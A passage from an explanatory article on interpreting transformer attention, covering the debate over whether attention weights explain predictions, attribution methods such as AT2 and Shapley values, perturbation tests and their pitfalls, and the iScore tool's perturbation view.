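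Vector length matters most for separators and punctuation, which have large weights but short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits the idea that separators act as attention sinks. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones but no smaller weights, so a display of weights tends to overstate the contribution of words like "the".

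Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether contributions identify related words better than weights do. They trained models to translate German into English, then matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. The choice of row had a larger effect. With contributions, the error rate rose to 41.4% when they used the attention row for the step that produced the English word instead of the row for the next step, which took that word as input.

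An inline display could show the length of each word's contribution instead of its weight, but the lengths don't sum to 1, so the legend would have to change. Length also doesn't capture direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector has little effect if later layers don't use its direction.

### Vectors that contain other words

In later layers, the vector at a word also holds information from elsewhere in the text, as with "a" in the "Ivory Coast" example. The attended word may then affect the output mainly through information that came from a different word.

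Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Several heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", where earlier heads have copied information from the first "Aunt" that marks the word as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers stopped the later heads from matching on this information, the model suggested generic aunt names instead. An underline under "Sally" would show where the heads attended, but not that the first "Aunt" had made it a good match.

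### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers began arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs, an older kind of model that reads a text in both directions. In these models, each word's vector contains information about its neighbours before a single attention layer combines the vectors into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews and answering questions about news articles.

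First, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the effect of leaving the word out, and the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the input. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For most tasks, the average τ between weights and gradients was below 0.5. The other two measures agreed better with each other than with the attention weights.

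The agreement was much stronger in a simpler model that didn't mix information between words before the attention layer. For online posts about baseball, τ rose from 0.07 to 0.79, and for negative IMDB film reviews it rose from 0.44 to 0.67. This suggests that mixing is a major reason why a word's attention weight can differ from its importance. Transformers mix information in every layer, so they probably have the same problem.

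"Attention is not Explanation" reports tests that kept the words and their vectors but changed the weights. Shuffling each text's weights 100 times often barely moved the prediction. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the model gave a score of 0.01 both times. But when a model had labelled a patient's hospital notes as showing diabetes, rightly or wrongly, changing the weights often changed the prediction a lot, perhaps because a few words in such notes are decisive.

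These experiments show that very different weights can often produce the same prediction, but not that the heavily weighted words are unimportant. Those words stayed in the text, and their information may have reached the neighbouring vectors.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They ran four tests, all on BiLSTMs.

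They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts. On one of them, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needs attention for such a task, so we learn little about attention by changing the weights. On the diabetes task, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary when no one deliberately alters them. The weights were quite stable for short film reviews but varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

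In the third test, they trained an adversary, a complete model, to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. It succeeded, but its attention weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text.

The last test gave weights from several sources to a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table shows the model's F1 scores.

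| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, while the adversary's were much worse on all but one. Learned weights therefore tend to pick out words that are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for a task even if the original model didn't rely on it.

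Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. Someone using an inline display to find out what influenced the output wants a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different weights can give the same predictions, and they advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

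Later work tried to make attention more faithful, for instance by making the weights sparser or including vector lengths. *Order in the Court* (2021) also recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers needed attention to be faithful when other saliency methods already existed. That is a good objection if the goal is to find influential words, but an attention display shows where a particular head gets its information, and those methods don't.

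### What attention shows in current models

The BiLSTMs in the dispute had one set of weights just before the output, whereas a current language model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested whether those heads together can predict what happens when part of a text is removed. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient that says how far to rely on it:

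score of a word = sum over all heads of (head's coefficient × head's weight on the word)

To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 example texts and hid about half the tokens at random, 32 times for each text. They measured how this changed the probability of the model's original answer, then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the changes well. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

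In one example, the question is how long a football player's shortest field goal was. One head in the Phi-3.5-mini model gives large weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the player's three field goals. Two other heads attend to apparently unrelated parts of the article, and a seemingly arbitrary token has the highest average score over all heads.

Overall, AT2 did better than average attention and about as well as methods that repeatedly remove parts of each new text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. So attention weights in current models do contain information about influence, but you need to know which heads to rely on. An inline display could colour words by their AT2 scores, as long as the legend labels them predicted effects instead of attention weights.

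#### Why a head attends to a word

Kamath and colleagues instead explain individual heads. They break the vectors at the selected and attended words into features, components that researchers can label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A match score is a dot product, so they can write it as a sum with one term for each pair of features. The largest terms show which features made the two words match.

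This revealed two kinds of head. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and one kind attends from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together. If the question says "red", the other kind attends from "red" to "banana" because they don't fit. When the researchers replaced yellow features with red ones in these heads' input, the attention shifted from the first kind to the second and the answer changed to "No". A dark underline under "banana" could therefore support either answer, depending on the head.

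The method explains the match score but not how that score is compared with other words' scores to produce a weight. It also needs a separately trained tool for finding features and can leave part of a model's calculation unexplained. Kamath and colleagues present case studies, so it is unclear how many heads have such a well-defined role.

### Changing a word and measuring the output

Anyone who can run the model can check a word's influence by perturbation, which means removing, hiding or replacing the word and measuring how the output changes. Suppose the text is "The doctor wore blue and the nurse wore green. She wore", and a head gives a large weight from "She" to "nurse". The check has five steps:

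1. Choose the output to measure before changing anything. Here it is the probability of "green" compared with "blue" as the next word. Probabilities are better than generated text, which can stay the same while they shift.
2. Run the original text.
3. Replace "nurse" with a word that fits the sentence and has the same number of tokens, and run the model again.
4. Do the same with "doctor", and with a word that shouldn't matter.
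5. Repeat with other replacements and other sentences.

These results are invented. The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the probability of "green" divided by the probability of "blue".

| Replacement | "green" | "blue" | Log ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.69 | – |
| nurse → pilot | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| doctor → pilot | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.61 | −0.08 |
| and → while | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.67 | −0.02 |

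Replacing "nurse" removes the preference for "green", while replacing "doctor" has little effect. But the replacement word, "pilot", has associations of its own, so the result also needs to hold with replacements like "clerk" and "teacher".

This tests the word's overall influence, not just its influence through the head on the screen, because "nurse" may also affect the output through other heads. To test one head, a program can leave the text unchanged and set the match score from "She" to "nurse" to minus infinity in that head only. The head's other weights from "She" then grow so that the total stays at 1.

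A small change in the output doesn't prove that the head is unimportant, because other heads can take over. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get the full effect. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that some later heads start attending to a word when earlier ones stop.

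It is also important to check that the intervention worked, because an unchanged output might only mean that the attention never moved. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests text-generating models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2, by shifting their attention. It confirms that 16–24% of the attention has moved before looking for a change in behaviour.

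### Where perturbation goes wrong

#### Unnatural text

Deleting "nurse" leaves "the wore green", and the output may change because the sentence is ungrammatical. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally requires that a faithful attribution (a set of scores for how much each part of the input matters) predict the effects of changes to the input, and that training has prepared the model for the changed inputs. Ordinary perturbation, such as deleting a word, fails the second condition. Gradients fail the first because sensitivity to a tiny change need not match the effect of removing a whole word.

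Each way of changing a word has its own problem:

| Method | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Delete the word | Breaks the grammar and moves all later words |
| Replace it with another word | Adds the new word's meaning |
| Replace it with a mask marker | Unfamiliar to models that never saw the marker in training |
| Stop all heads from attending to it | Leaves a gap that the model may never have seen in training |

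BERT learned to fill in masked words, so a mask marker is a reasonable choice for that model. GPT-2 has no such marker, so a natural replacement word is usually better. If two ways of changing the word give very different results, the effect probably depends on the method as well as the word.

The amount of text removed also affects the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a bias in tests where a word's score sets the chance of keeping it. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which can make it look better. The paper therefore adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text. Similarly, a fair comparison of two words changes the same number of tokens for each.

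#### Words that matter together

Changing one word at a time can miss words that back each other up. Suppose a model rates the review "An excellent film, truly superb" as positive with a probability of 0.95:

| Words removed | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| excellent | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| superb | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Each word seems unimportant when removed alone because the other is still there. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a word's effect over every order of removal. Removing "excellent" first lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing it after "superb" lowers it by 0.39, so its Shapley value is 0.205. The value for "superb" is 0.195, and the two add up to the full drop of 0.40 from removing both words.

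The drawback is that an exact calculation needs a run for every combination of words, which is more than a million runs for 20 words. An approach that needs fewer runs is to remove random sets of words and fit a simple model that gives each word one score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 random removals per text.

Another option is to remove parts of the text one after another without putting them back. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this with whole sentences, starting with the highest-scoring one. The faster the probability of the original answer falls, the better the scores. However, the method replaces the sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text, so part of the fall may come from the unusual input.

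### Perturbation in iScore

The Input Perturbation view in iScore makes these changes automatically. It can hide each token or sentence of a student's summary, replace words with synonyms, or correct the spelling. The model scores each new version, and the view underlines the changed text in a colour that shows the difference from the original score. One colour scale runs from red for lower scores to blue for higher scores, and another shows only the size of the change. These underlines look much like the attention underlines, but they show a measured effect on the score instead of an attention weight.

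The colour of a word's underline shows the largest change caused by any of its synonyms, so a word with 12 synonyms has more chances to get a dark line than a word with one.

One engineer found that removing the first sentence lowered some scores by nearly 90%. That percentage is hard to interpret because iScore measures how many standard deviations a summary is above or below average. A 90% drop could mean a fall from 0.68 to 0.07 or from 0.10 to 0.01, and the first is a much larger change. Reporting the drop in standard deviations would be clearer.

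The engineers suspected that the models relied on the start of the summary because the classification token is there. But a good first sentence often gives the main idea, which the Content score is supposed to reward. Moving the sentence to the end would help separate the two explanations. If the score stayed high, the sentence's content would matter more than its position. The models retrained with global attention on the summary depended less on the first sentence, which suggests that its content did not fully explain the drop in score.

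Removing punctuation, which had dark attention underlines in the final layers, sharply lowered both the Content and Wording scores. The drop is consistent with the weights, but they may not be the reason for it. A summary with no punctuation is probably unlike most of the training examples, and Kobayashi and colleagues showed that punctuation can have large weights and contribute little. Hiding one comma at a time would test the effect with a smaller change to the input.

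All three engineers found this view the most useful for building trust, which makes sense because it shows changes in the score itself, and an engineer can show a teacher what happens when a sentence is missing. One said that "trust can be achieved even without full transparency". The view is the slowest part of the tool, since every changed version needs another run of the model. Hiding each token of a 105-token summary once takes 105 runs. Coscia and colleagues acknowledge that the view ignores interactions between words and suggest Shapley values, which would take even longer. One engineer wanted to change several neighbouring words at once, which would catch some of these interactions in less time than Shapley values.

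### When weight and perturbation disagree

In this table, a weight is large if it is unusually high for the head, and an effect is large if it is clearly bigger than the effect of changing unrelated words.

| Weight | Effect of changing the word | Conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The word matters, and this head may be one of the routes | Block the weight in this head and measure the output again |
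| Large | Small | The word may contribute little, or other words may provide the same information | Measure its contribution, then change it together with related words |
| Small | Large | The word matters, but probably through other heads or other words' vectors | Look at other heads and earlier layers |
| Small | Small | There is no sign that the word matters on its own | Change it together with words of similar meaning |
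| Any | No larger than for unrelated words | The change may have disrupted the text, or the output may not depend on this word | Try a more natural replacement |
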